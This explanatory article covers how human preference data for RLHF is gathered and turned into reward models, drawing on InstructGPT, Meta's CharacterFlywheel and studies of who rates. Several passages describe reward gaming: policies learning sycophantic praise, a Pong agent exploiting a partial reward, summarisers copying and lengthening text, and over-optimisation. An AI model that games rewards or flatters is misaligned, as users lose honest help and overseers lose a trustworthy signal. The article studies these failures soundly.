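# How human preference and feedback data is collected at scale, and how the choice of signal shapes what AI models learn

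## How human reactions become training data

A language model like the one behind ChatGPT learns in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, it reads a very large body of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The result is a base model, which does little more than continue text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on training methods, explains that a base model given one quiz question may simply produce another, because quiz questions tend to come in lists in its training text. The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant, partly by using records of how people react to answers.

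The best-known way to use those records is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers ask people which of two answers is better, train one model to predict their choices, and train a second model to write answers that the first one scores highly. What the second model learns depends on which reactions developers record and from whom.

### From a prompt to a product

Suppose a user pastes in a cover letter for a bookkeeping job and asks whether it is ready to send. The model writes two answers. Answer A is mostly praise, with two small wording changes. Answer B is critical, because the letter leaves out the applicant's payroll experience, which the job requires. A rater, someone the developer pays or recruits to judge answers, reads both and picks A. The record of that choice is called a preference label.

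The standard process for turning human reactions into training data comes from InstructGPT, a model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022). OpenAI's raters first wrote example answers for about 13,000 prompts, and the base model, GPT-3, learned to imitate them. The raters then ranked the resulting model's answers, four to nine at a time. Ranking saves effort because ordering nine answers once yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

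Developers can't pay people to read every answer a model writes during training, so they train a reward model to predict the raters' choices. The reward model is a network that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number as a score. The model that writes the answers, called the policy, then responds to new prompts. The reward model scores the responses in place of the raters, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. For this step, the InstructGPT team used 31,000 customer prompts and no new human labels. If the reward model has learned from choices like the one above to give higher scores to answers that contain praise, the policy will learn to praise cover letters.

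Finally, the company tests the new model on users. In an A/B test, it gives the new model to randomly chosen users and the old one to the rest, then compares how the two groups behave, for example how many click a thumbs-up or come back the next day. Some products also show a user two answers side by side and ask for a choice. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that some companies train on these choices while others only use them to compare models. The main InstructGPT test used hired raters instead of users. They judged answers to prompts from customers whose data the team had kept out of training.

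A rater's choice and a user's thumbs-up are explicit feedback, because the person means to evaluate the answer. Implicit feedback is an action that someone takes for another purpose and a developer later interprets as an evaluation. The job applicant might copy the suggested wording into the letter, rephrase the question, or close the window. Closing the window could mean that the applicant got what they needed or that they gave up, and the log looks the same in both cases.

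### From choices to scores

The usual tool for turning choices into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952. Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the scores of the two answers. The probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Say the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1.0, and the formula returns 0.73. If the scores are right, about 73 raters in 100 will pick A.

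The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 0.73. Because the zero point is arbitrary, Ouyang and colleagues fixed it by shifting all scores until the raters' own example answers averaged zero. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, using the gap between two players' ratings to estimate how likely one is to beat the other.

To learn the scores, the network needs a penalty for bad predictions. This penalty, the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the rater actually made:

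$$L = -\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

If the rater picks A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater picks B, it is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss, which widens the gap between the two scores when a label agrees with the prediction and narrows it when a label disagrees. Less expected labels have a larger effect, so here a disagreeing label changes the gap about 2.7 times as strongly as an agreeing one. Over many raters, these effects cancel out once the predicted share of choices matches the real share. A gap of 1.0 is therefore an estimate that people pick A about 73% of the time. It doesn't measure how much better A is or why people like it.

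In practice most prompts get few judgments, so the reward model has to generalise from similar comparisons. The InstructGPT reward models predicted raters' choices nearly as often as raters agreed with one another, which was 72.6% of the time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters whose labels they had trained on and 69.6% of the choices of other raters.

### From scores to behaviour

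A policy that chases the score without restraint will sooner or later find answers that score well and read badly. Developers therefore subtract a charge for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer from the policy $\pi$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from producing only a handful of high-scoring answers.

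*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name (DPO) that trains the policy on preference labels in one step, without a separate reward model. This is possible because the best policy for this objective already implies a score for every answer. The score is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model, plus a term that is the same for all answers to a prompt. Developers can put this score straight into the Bradley-Terry loss, where the shared term cancels.

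### What people say, what they choose and what is good for them

A preference label records only which answer a person chose, which can differ from what they say they want and from what would help them. Many job applicants would say they want honest criticism of a cover letter before sending it. Shown one answer that praises the letter and one that criticizes it, some of them would pick the praise, even though the criticism is more likely to get them the job. The person choosing may also be someone other than the user. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their raters had not written the prompts, so a rater's reading of a request could differ from what the user meant.

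Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, cites the economists Amartya Sen and Albert Hirschman. Sen argued in 1973 that choice and preference are different things, and Hirschman argued in 1984 that people have preferences about their own preferences, as a smoker may wish not to want cigarettes. Lambert also criticizes reducing a person's preferences to a single score. The classic justification for doing so is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947, which holds only under certain conditions. One condition is that somebody who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. In Lambert's view, essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF, because preferences drift during labelling, depend on how the question is framed and have many dimensions.

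That objection is fair when the score is read as a measure of what people value. It is weaker when the score is used to predict choices, since reward models predict new raters' choices well above chance. The trouble starts when developers train hard on predicted choices and hope the resulting model will improve users' welfare. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, points out that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences. A policy that does well on them may fail users' long-term interests. For example, a rater who spends a few minutes on a cover letter never finds out whether the applicant got an interview.

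### Early history

Modern RLHF began with simulated robots and video games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which showed better behaviour. Each comparison took three to five seconds. On a set of simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the tasks' true scoring rules. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which it was unclear how to write a scoring rule by hand, using 900 of their own comparisons in less than an hour. To allow for human error, their loss function assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time.

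The paper also reports an early failure in which the team gathered all its comparisons at the start of training. The program playing the tennis-like game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever scoring any, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, so the policy learned only that part. The team fixed this by collecting new comparisons of the policy's current behaviour.

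OpenAI soon applied the method to text. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) collected 60,000 labels on summaries and asked raters only to make sure that the summaries were accurate. Sentences copied whole from the source are bound to be accurate, so the raters favoured them and the models learned to copy.

For the next project, in 2020, the company hired about 80 contractors, paid them by the hour and kept in close touch with them about what a good summary was. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), trained on their comparisons, beat a 12-billion-parameter model that had only imitated human summaries. Some of the gain came from length, because raters tended to like longer summaries and the models drifted to the longest that the rules allowed. With length held equal, raters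 preferred a 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 65% of the time, down from 70%. The team also varied how hard it trained against the reward model. Past a certain point, raters found the summaries worse even though the predicted score kept climbing. One summary from the heaviest training begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". This effect is known as over-optimisation.

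InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to many kinds of requests, using about 40 contractors and comparisons on 33,000 prompts. Raters preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter version to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. These raters came from the same team of contractors that had supplied the training labels, but a separate group, hired through the same vendors, had similar preferences despite having produced none of the training data. Ouyang and colleagues limited their claim, describing the model as aligned to the preferences of a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers".

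### Human preference data in 2026

Developers have since moved away from the three-step process of 2022. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the change through published recipes. In 2024 open recipes settled on training models to imitate examples, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a maths answer is correct or code passes its tests. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek made large-scale training on such checks central to its R1 model. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields and then merging them into one.

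It is hard to establish how much human preference data is still used in training. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a recorded conversation about the survey, Lambert guesses that some is still in use, that synthetic data plays a much bigger part, and that reward models are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning. Other 2026 work gives human feedback a larger role. *Who's in Charge?* describes it as still central to post-training, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* says most providers depend heavily on RLHF, though it criticizes how little they disclose. Both accounts could be accurate, since human choices might shape an assistant's manner while making up a small part of its training. But the detailed recipes come mainly from developers who publish their models, and Lambert concedes that the balance between human and AI-written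 labels in the latest systems is unknown.

A program can check a sum, but no program can check whether a cover letter is ready to send. For work that programs can't check, *JudgmentBench* (2026) identifies preferences and rubrics as the two main sources of supervision. A rubric is a list of criteria; a language model judges an answer on each one, and the results add up to a score. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature from the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网) on people whose job is to teach AI, traces the demand for rubrics to a worry that chatbots trained on ratings had learned to sound clever but were still unreliable. AI companies have since paid professionals billions of dollars to describe what good work in their field looks like. Meanwhile, AI-written preference labels have taken over much of the volume because they cost far less. A chapter summary from the publisher Manning describes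 human labels as noisy with little bias and AI labels as biased with little noise, which is why some developers send the hard or sensitive cases to people.

OpenAI still employs people to rate its chatbot's answers, as Schwartz reported in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (2026), citing the news site 404 Media. According to industry sources in *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), model developers in China also buy records of ordinary behaviour. They pay up to 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for a single record of a user's actions, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete recording of someone doing a task at work.

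## Paid raters: recruitment, instructions and quality checks

AI companies usually buy human labels from firms that recruit raters, manage the work and deliver the results in batches. InstructGPT had about 40 contractors, but some OpenAI projects now include more than ten thousand, according to an internal document cited in the 404 Media news article *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026).

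Companies publish little about this work. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, nobody has released an open model together with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Outsiders learn about the work mostly from a few company papers, buyers' accounts and raters who talk to reporters.

### Contracts, pay and screening

According to Lambert, vendors of preference data have a limited number of raters, so they favour customers with large budgets or famous names, and a newcomer may have to wait. Customers book work in busy fields such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead. Lambert also reports that some vendors have failed to deliver until a customer threatened legal or financial action.

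A small contract costs about $500,000 and might run for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The buyer uses the early deliveries to clear up misunderstandings, and expects to throw away a larger share of them than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the labels should visibly improve the model. A team doing this for the first time may see no improvement and still have to take the remaining deliveries. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of these labels probably never reach a final model.

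Pay varies. A rater on the freelance platform Outlier told Nieman Lab that most projects averaged $17 to $20 an hour. The rater works in half-hour blocks, reading real, anonymized chats from products such as Meta AI and ChatGPT and scoring the answers against a rubric. For a cover letter, the rater checks that it mentions the experience the job calls for, makes grammatical sense and has the right tone. People who review ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI earn more than $50 an hour, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026). One of them called the work "very rote".

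Raters' time limits matter as well as their pay. The blog post *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* quotes the newspaper's interviews with people who rate answers for Google. One rater's limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15, and in that time the rater had to read, fact-check and score about 500 words per response. The rater began to doubt the quality of the work.

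Developers may also test applicants before hiring them. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had applicants flag sensitive text and rank answers, then compared their judgments with those of its own researchers. It favoured people who matched the researchers about 75% of the time or more and who wrote good answers to sensitive prompts. A test like this selects for careful readers but also for people who already share the researchers' taste, so some of the later agreement among raters comes from how the company hired them.

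### What the instructions decide

Raters work from written guidelines, which Lambert describes as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. A well-known example is the set OpenAI released for InstructGPT. OpenAI wanted answers to be helpful, truthful and harmless, and these aims can conflict. It asked raters to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training labels, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases during the final evaluation. The same rater could therefore choose differently between the same two answers at each stage. In the final evaluation, the more helpful answer could still win if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice.

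OpenAI's more recent guidelines cover how far a chatbot may sound like a person. According to Tech Times UK, ChatGPT may write "I found some information" but not "as a chef, I like to..." or "I know what that's like". Suppose a user writes that their dog has died, and one answer offers only sympathy while another adds "I know what that's like". Many people would find the second answer warmer, but under the guidelines a rater should mark it down, presumably because a chatbot hasn't had that experience.

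That may well be the better outcome, because training could reward false claims of shared experience if OpenAI let raters follow their own preferences. But the resulting label records a decision by whoever wrote the guidelines, and nothing in the data distinguishes it from the rater's own preference. Adding more raters who apply the rule therefore provides no more evidence that people want it. One reviewer complained that the rules change constantly and often conflict. If so, labels from different months may follow different policies.

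### The rating screen and the batches

On an early Anthropic screen that Lambert reproduces, the rater chats with a model and chooses between two answers at the bottom of the page, with space for notes and an overall score. On many such screens, raters also mark how much better the preferred answer is. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic used an eight-point scale, which has no middle option for a tie. Developers often discard the information about how strong a preference was. Anthropic, for example, converted both slight and strong preferences into a win for one answer before training the reward model.

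The two answers should come from the newest version of the model, or at least a closely related one. Models differ in how they answer, so labels on an old model's answers may contain little information about the mistakes a new one makes. The Pong program that volleyed endlessly had this problem. Meta's Llama 2 team collected preference data in 14 stages. If the model isn't ready, the buyer can't simply postpone the raters, because vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead.

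Developers also have to choose which conversations raters see. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team had millions of conversations, far too many to label, so it removed those with privacy or safety problems and then thinned out near-duplicates. It made sure that at least 10% of the remaining samples were opening exchanges and that no character supplied more than 3%. Raters saw the character's description, the conversation so far and the latest answer or answers. They chose the more engaging answer, could rewrite a poor one, and reported whether the model had refused a harmless request or used a stock phrase.

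Some checks come after the rating. Meta filtered out pairs whose answers differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to reward those features. One especially subjective task was judging when a character should send a picture without being asked. Several people reviewed each case, and the team kept only the cases with high agreement. On OpenAI's projects, some contractors review the work of others.

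### Finished conversations and live chats

Some of Meta's raters read a finished conversation and judged only the last answer. Others chatted with a character and judged its answers after every turn.

A finished conversation can come from a real user, with their own spelling and moods, but the rater has to guess what that user wanted. In a live chat, the rater knows what they meant and notices if the model forgets it. But the rater is being paid to play a user, and any flattery in the answer is aimed at the person scoring it. Lambert lists as an open question for the field whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, and credits the AI researcher John Schulman with inspiring the question. Having someone else judge might reduce sycophancy, but it would make live chats impractical because the conversation couldn't continue until that person had chosen an answer.

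Developers also have to choose which answer the conversation continues from. When they collect training data, they usually continue from the one the rater preferred, so a rater's early choices shape the rest of the conversation. When Nie and colleagues used live chats to compare two models, they instead continued from an answer picked at random, so that the history wouldn't favour either model.

The two kinds of label also differed in how well older data predicted newer choices. The team trained a series of reward models, each on all the labels collected up to a certain date, and tested them on later batches. A model trained on data up to 23 September 2024 correctly predicted 50.3% of the choices in the live-chat batch dated 18 October, and 50.0% and 51.3% in the next two, where random guessing would get 50%. Its accuracy on finished conversations from the same batches was somewhat higher,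 at 56% to 58%.

More recent training data helped, though not much. A reward model trained on data up to 18 November predicted 54.6% of live-chat choices in the batch of 29 December, and 61.9% of choices on finished conversations. Adding the December labels to the training data raised those figures to 66.9% and 74.2%. Accuracy on old batches barely changed, so the new labels neither erased what the model had learned from earlier data nor improved it much.

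Nie and colleagues attribute the poor results on live chats to the changing nature of live conversation, and say they kept the guidelines as consistent as they could. The accuracies alone aren't enough to confirm that explanation, because the chat model also changed between batches and raters may have brought up different subjects. Live-chat choices were also harder to predict, with accuracy of only 61% to 67% even on batches included in the training data. Most of the models that Meta released this way raised engagement, so a reward model can be useful without predicting next month's live chats. But a score that is no better than chance on new conversations is a poor guide to how a new model will do in them, which is a good reason to pay for fresh batches.

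### How often raters agree

Raters who see the same two answers often disagree. InstructGPT's training raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group that had supplied no training labels agreed 77.3% of the time. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, raters agreed with the company's researchers on 77% of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. Agreement was lower in Anthropic's first large preference dataset, where the company's researchers agreed with its crowd workers about 63% of the time (Bai et al., 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The tasks differed, so these rates don't measure the teams' relative skill.

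It helps to translate such a rate into a margin. Suppose that every pair of answers is equally hard and that each rater independently picks the more popular answer with probability $p$. Two raters agree if both pick it or both pick the other one:

$$\text{agreement} = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

An agreement rate of 72.6% then gives $p \approx 0.84$, and 63% gives $p \approx 0.75$. So even a reward model that always picked the more popular answer would match only 84% or 75% of individual labels. Real pairs range from those with an obvious winner to near toss-ups, and an average doesn't show that variation.

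A common remedy is to have several people judge each pair, which multiplies the cost. Nie and colleagues tested whether the extra labels are worth it. Three raters independently judged each pair in a set drawn from real user conversations, and the team made three training sets from their labels. One kept only the pairs on which all three raters agreed. Another kept every label, including those that contradicted each other. The last kept one randomly chosen label per pair, to simulate having a single rater. The team trained a reward model on each set, then tested each model on unanimous pairs and on single random labels.

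| Training labels | Scores each answer separately: single-label test | Scores each answer separately: unanimous test | Compares both answers: single-label test | Compares both answers: unanimous test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| All labels, conflicts included | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

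Single labels worked about as well as unanimous ones for training, but they were close to useless for testing reward models that score each answer separately. Training on unanimous pairs improved such a model by four points on the unanimous test and by almost nothing on the single-label test. Models that compare both answers at once gained 1.5 to 2.4 points on the single-label test, less than half their gains on the unanimous test.

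A careless label does less harm in training data than in a test set, because other labels on similar answers offset it during training, while in a test it counts against the model. When three raters split two to one, a label drawn at random from the three disagrees with the majority a third of the time, so even a model that always predicted the majority's choice would be marked wrong on about a third of those pairs. A team with a fixed budget could therefore buy single labels on many pairs for training and save triple labels for the test set.

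This advice has limits. Untrained models score higher on unanimous pairs, which shows that these pairs are easier, so the test mostly measures whether a model has learned the clear-cut cases. The raters were judging how engaging an answer was, and Nie and colleagues warn that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement, since two careless fact-checkers can miss the same mistake.

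### Project Lily

In September 2026, 404 Media reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and criticize the replies. Internal documents described work to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and less likely to present itself as human. The contractors sometimes read whole conversations, including sensitive personal information.

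The contractors don't see usernames. But Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that above the prompt, they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes includes past uses and where the person may live. The summary should help a rater judge whether a reply suits the person who asked, which InstructGPT's raters could only guess, but it also makes that person easier to identify.

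According to Tech Times UK, the contractors flag only obvious factual mistakes and work separately from the teams that look for threats of harm. If so, their labels mostly affect ChatGPT's style. A reviewer could pass an answer because it was direct and free of emojis, and miss a less obvious factual error.

OpenAI responded that it tries to remove personal information before conversations reach the contractors, but acknowledged that some sensitive details still get through. It uses a model called Privacy Filter for this, and warns on the model's page that it can miss unusual identifiers or remove too little when it has little context. When 404 Media asked where OpenAI tells users that people may read their chats, the company didn't answer. After the article came out, it pointed to a help page. OpenAI's policy lets it use consumer conversations to improve its models unless a user opts out,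 and allows authorized staff and service providers to see them.

Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human reviewers, for users who have switched the setting on, and said it removes account identifiers first. Google notifies Gemini users that people review some saved chats. Constantin argues that European law gives OpenAI little leeway over informing users. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that a company's duty to inform people applies when it collects their data, so the duty would apply whether or not a contractor could work out who wrote a prompt.

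Two ChatGPT users have since filed a proposed class action against OpenAI. They allege that the company misled them about the privacy of their conversations, because "strangers" at outside firms review millions of chats without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. If the dispute leads many users to opt out, raters will see only the conversations of those who stay in, who may well use ChatGPT for less private things.

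### Raters who use AI or choose badly on purpose

A week after the first article, Cox reported that firms had dismissed contractors on OpenAI projects for using AI to do the rating. Cox spoke to three of OpenAI's contractors, two of whom said they knew of such dismissals. One said it happened "all the time". Another admitted to using AI, saying they "just needed a little boost", and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

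The contractors who review other people's work check for AI use by looking for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast completion. Their instructions forbid detection software such as GPTZero as unreliable and require them to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. They must not tell a suspected rater which signs they noticed, since that would make AI use easier to hide. Mercor, which had hired two of Cox's sources, said that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

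These accounts establish that it happens, but not how often. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) offers a rough comparison from research studies. It surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had paid crowd workers for written answers. Forty-four of the 100 had noticed AI-generated responses. The figure was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that newer researchers had missed some. Of the 44 who noticed, 57% excluded at least some suspect answers, while 14% kept some without marking them. Nine respondents admitted to using AI on the survey itself.

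Velutharambath and colleagues also cite two studies of the workers themselves. One estimated that 30% to 40% of crowd workers used language models to produce text. In the other, 34% of participants on the research platform Prolific said they had used one to answer open-ended questions. None of these numbers can be assumed to apply to preference labels, because choosing between two answers takes less effort than writing a paragraph, so raters may be less tempted to use a model. But model use is harder to detect in preference labels, because a click has no writing style. Unless raters must also explain their choices, reviewers have little evidence to check apart from speed.

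A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox they had tried to sabotage the training by either choosing answers at random or picking the worst one. They weren't sure it made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too.

### What each fault does to the labels

A saboteur can reasonably doubt that bad labels do much harm when they are spread thinly over many pairs. Suppose two answers have a true score gap of 1.0, so that 73% of attentive raters would pick A. If one rater in ten clicks at random, A's share falls to 71%, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives a gap of 0.89. If one in ten deliberately picks the answer they think is worse, the share falls to 68% and the gap to 0.78. This moves the share twice as far as random clicking, but the reward model still learns the right order, with less confidence, and the developer needs more labels to reach the same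 precision. Sabotage is more serious when one person supplies most of the labels on a narrow subject, because there are few honest labels to outweigh it.

Hiring more raters does not correct a bias they share. Suppose two answers are equally good, but hurried raters pick the one with the stronger opening 60% of the time. Lambert calls this tendency prefix bias, and a 15-minute limit seems unlikely to help. The reward model learns a gap of about 0.4 between the two answers' scores, when there should be none. Ten times as many raters under the same conditions would only make the estimate of that false gap more precise. Clumsy guidelines have a similar effect, since every rater who follows them makes the same mistake.

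Copying from a chatbot can produce the same numbers. Suppose four raters in five choose honestly and split evenly between two answers, while the fifth pastes both into a chatbot that always picks A. A again gets 60% of the votes, but the extra votes reflect the chatbot's bias, and the developer has paid human rates for them. If the chatbot is related to the model being trained, the model learns from some of its own habits, labelled as human preferences.

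Ordinary quality checks may do little to catch raters who copy from a chatbot. Comparing raters will eventually expose those who click at random, because they disagree with everyone, including one another. But raters who copy from the same chatbot tend to agree with one another and stay consistent from day to day. A firm that removed the raters with the lowest agreement could keep the copyists and dismiss honest people with unusual taste.

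## Who is asked, and how disagreement is averaged

Even careful, honest raters can teach a model the wrong behavior if their preferences differ from those of the people who will use it. Rating teams are often small. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's first large preference dataset had 115 raters, and 28 of them supplied most of the labels. Raters also disagree with one another, and training a reward model to give each answer a single score requires some way to resolve those disagreements.

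### Choosing the raters

A convenience sample consists of whoever is easy to reach, such as people already registered with a rating firm. A quota sample sets a target for each group, such as equal numbers of men and women, and takes whoever comes forward until the targets are met. A representative sample has the same make-up as the population it stands for. The surest way to get one is to pick people at random from the whole population. Online studies can rarely do this, so they match their samples to the census on a few traits, such as age and ethnicity. A matched sample may still differ from the population in other traits, such as how much people enjoy online surveys.

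The kind of rater a developer needs depends on the rater's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the developer's own judgment, for instance by deciding which answer fits company policy. They may supply evidence, in which case the developer should choose people who know the subject. Or they may have authority to decide on the public's behalf, in which case random, representative selection matters most because their authority depends on it. OpenAI's screening test for InstructGPT favoured applicants who agreed with its researchers, which suits raters who extend the company's judgment but would be hard to defend for raters who decide on the public's behalf.

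For that last role, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, suggest borrowing the methods for selecting citizens' assemblies. They also suggest letting the people an AI system affects elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust.

### PRISM

In late 2023, a team led from Oxford recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific to study how much it matters who is asked (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). They matched their British and American samples to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere, they ran 33 national studies with quotas so that countries with many Prolific workers wouldn't dominate. The full sample still leaned white, Western and educated.

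The team asked each participant to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something related to their values, and two about a subject that divides their community. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", then continued the conversation with the highest-rated model. The instructions did not define a good answer, as company guidelines do.

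People from different groups raised somewhat different subjects. Older participants talked more about elections and travel, for example, and women and non-binary participants talked more about gender. But Kirk and colleagues found that people's tastes still differed when they asked nearly the same question. In one such set of questions, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked about whether God exists.

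The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. Google's palm-2 ranked four places lower among participants in the US than it did overall, while llama-7b ranked seven places lower in Asia and mistral-7b seven places higher in Africa. The ranking also depended on the subject, with zephyr-7b doing well in conversations about controversies but not in unguided ones, and claude-2 doing the reverse.

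Some of this movement is noise. When Kirk and colleagues drew random groups of 100 participants, the top ten models were nearly tied, and the regional groups were only fractions of the sample. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) switched between pools of raters on two datasets and found that many individual labels changed while a ranking of six models stayed the same. But the switch typically moved a model's win rate by about 1.9 percentage points. Jha calculates that shifts of this size would change at least one model's place in 86% of ten-model rankings and almost every twenty-model ranking. PRISM ranked 21 models, so a shift of one or two places means little, though a seven-place shift is harder to dismiss.

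Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small panel choose a model. They drew 10 to 100 people from the US sample, selected the model the panel rated highest, and checked how well it suited everyone else. Smaller panels more often picked a worse model. Panels of 100 men chose worse for the population than representative panels of the same size. Panels of 100 white people appeared to choose slightly better for the population as a whole but worse for people who weren't white, a loss that was not visible in the overall average. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the four on screen, compared with 25% under random choice.

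### Community Alignment

In a later, larger study by Zhang and colleagues at Meta, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matching each national population on age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and chose one of four short answers to each. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 model, and the team picked the other three to express different values.

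Most of these sets varied along one of two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from a worldwide survey. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, centred on economic and physical security, to self-expression. People in all five countries spread out widely along both scales, and the national patterns looked much alike, so a person's country was a poor guide to which values they would favour on everyday requests.

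In the survey, the share of choices that went to the default Llama answer varied by country: 61% in the US, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. A developer who tested only on Americans would conclude that people usually prefer the default, even though most choices in Brazil and India went to other answers. Part of the gap may come from language, because most participants outside the US read answers translated from English. The survey didn't rank models by country, so it can't show whether the top-ranked model would also differ.

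The team then built a preference dataset called Community Alignment. For it, 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries made 233,319 comparisons during 2025, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. Their instructions were to rely only on their own opinion and ignore what the company might value. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on a single prompt.

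These raters were less representative than the YouGov sample. In India, 69% were men. People over 55 struggled with the rating software and needed help by video call. Everyone had to know some English, because the instructions were in English and the vendor checked written explanations in English. This probably made it harder to recruit people with less education. The team ran a second wave of recruitment and chose a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but couldn't balance it on education.

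### When the answers are too alike

Raters can only choose among the answers they are shown. Suppose a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would welcome comfort that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular reply. If the model generates four secular replies, the labels won't show this difference, however many religious raters the developer recruits.

Zhang and colleagues found that this happens often. They collected answers from 21 models to the requests in their survey. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values, and their range covered only 41% of people's scores. When a model wrote four separate answers to a request, the set contained a traditional answer 15% of the time on average and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time.

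The 41% figure may understate the match between models and people. The main analysis left out every choice of the default Llama answer, which removed 61% of American choices. If the requests were split evenly between the two scales, about three choices determined a typical American's position on each scale, and three casual choices can put someone far from the middle. Including the default answers moved people towards self-expression, though many in every country stayed on the survival side.

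As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four answers together "that represent diverse values". Sets written this way included a traditional answer 60% of the time and a survival-oriented one 53%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer in the set makes another of the same kind less likely.

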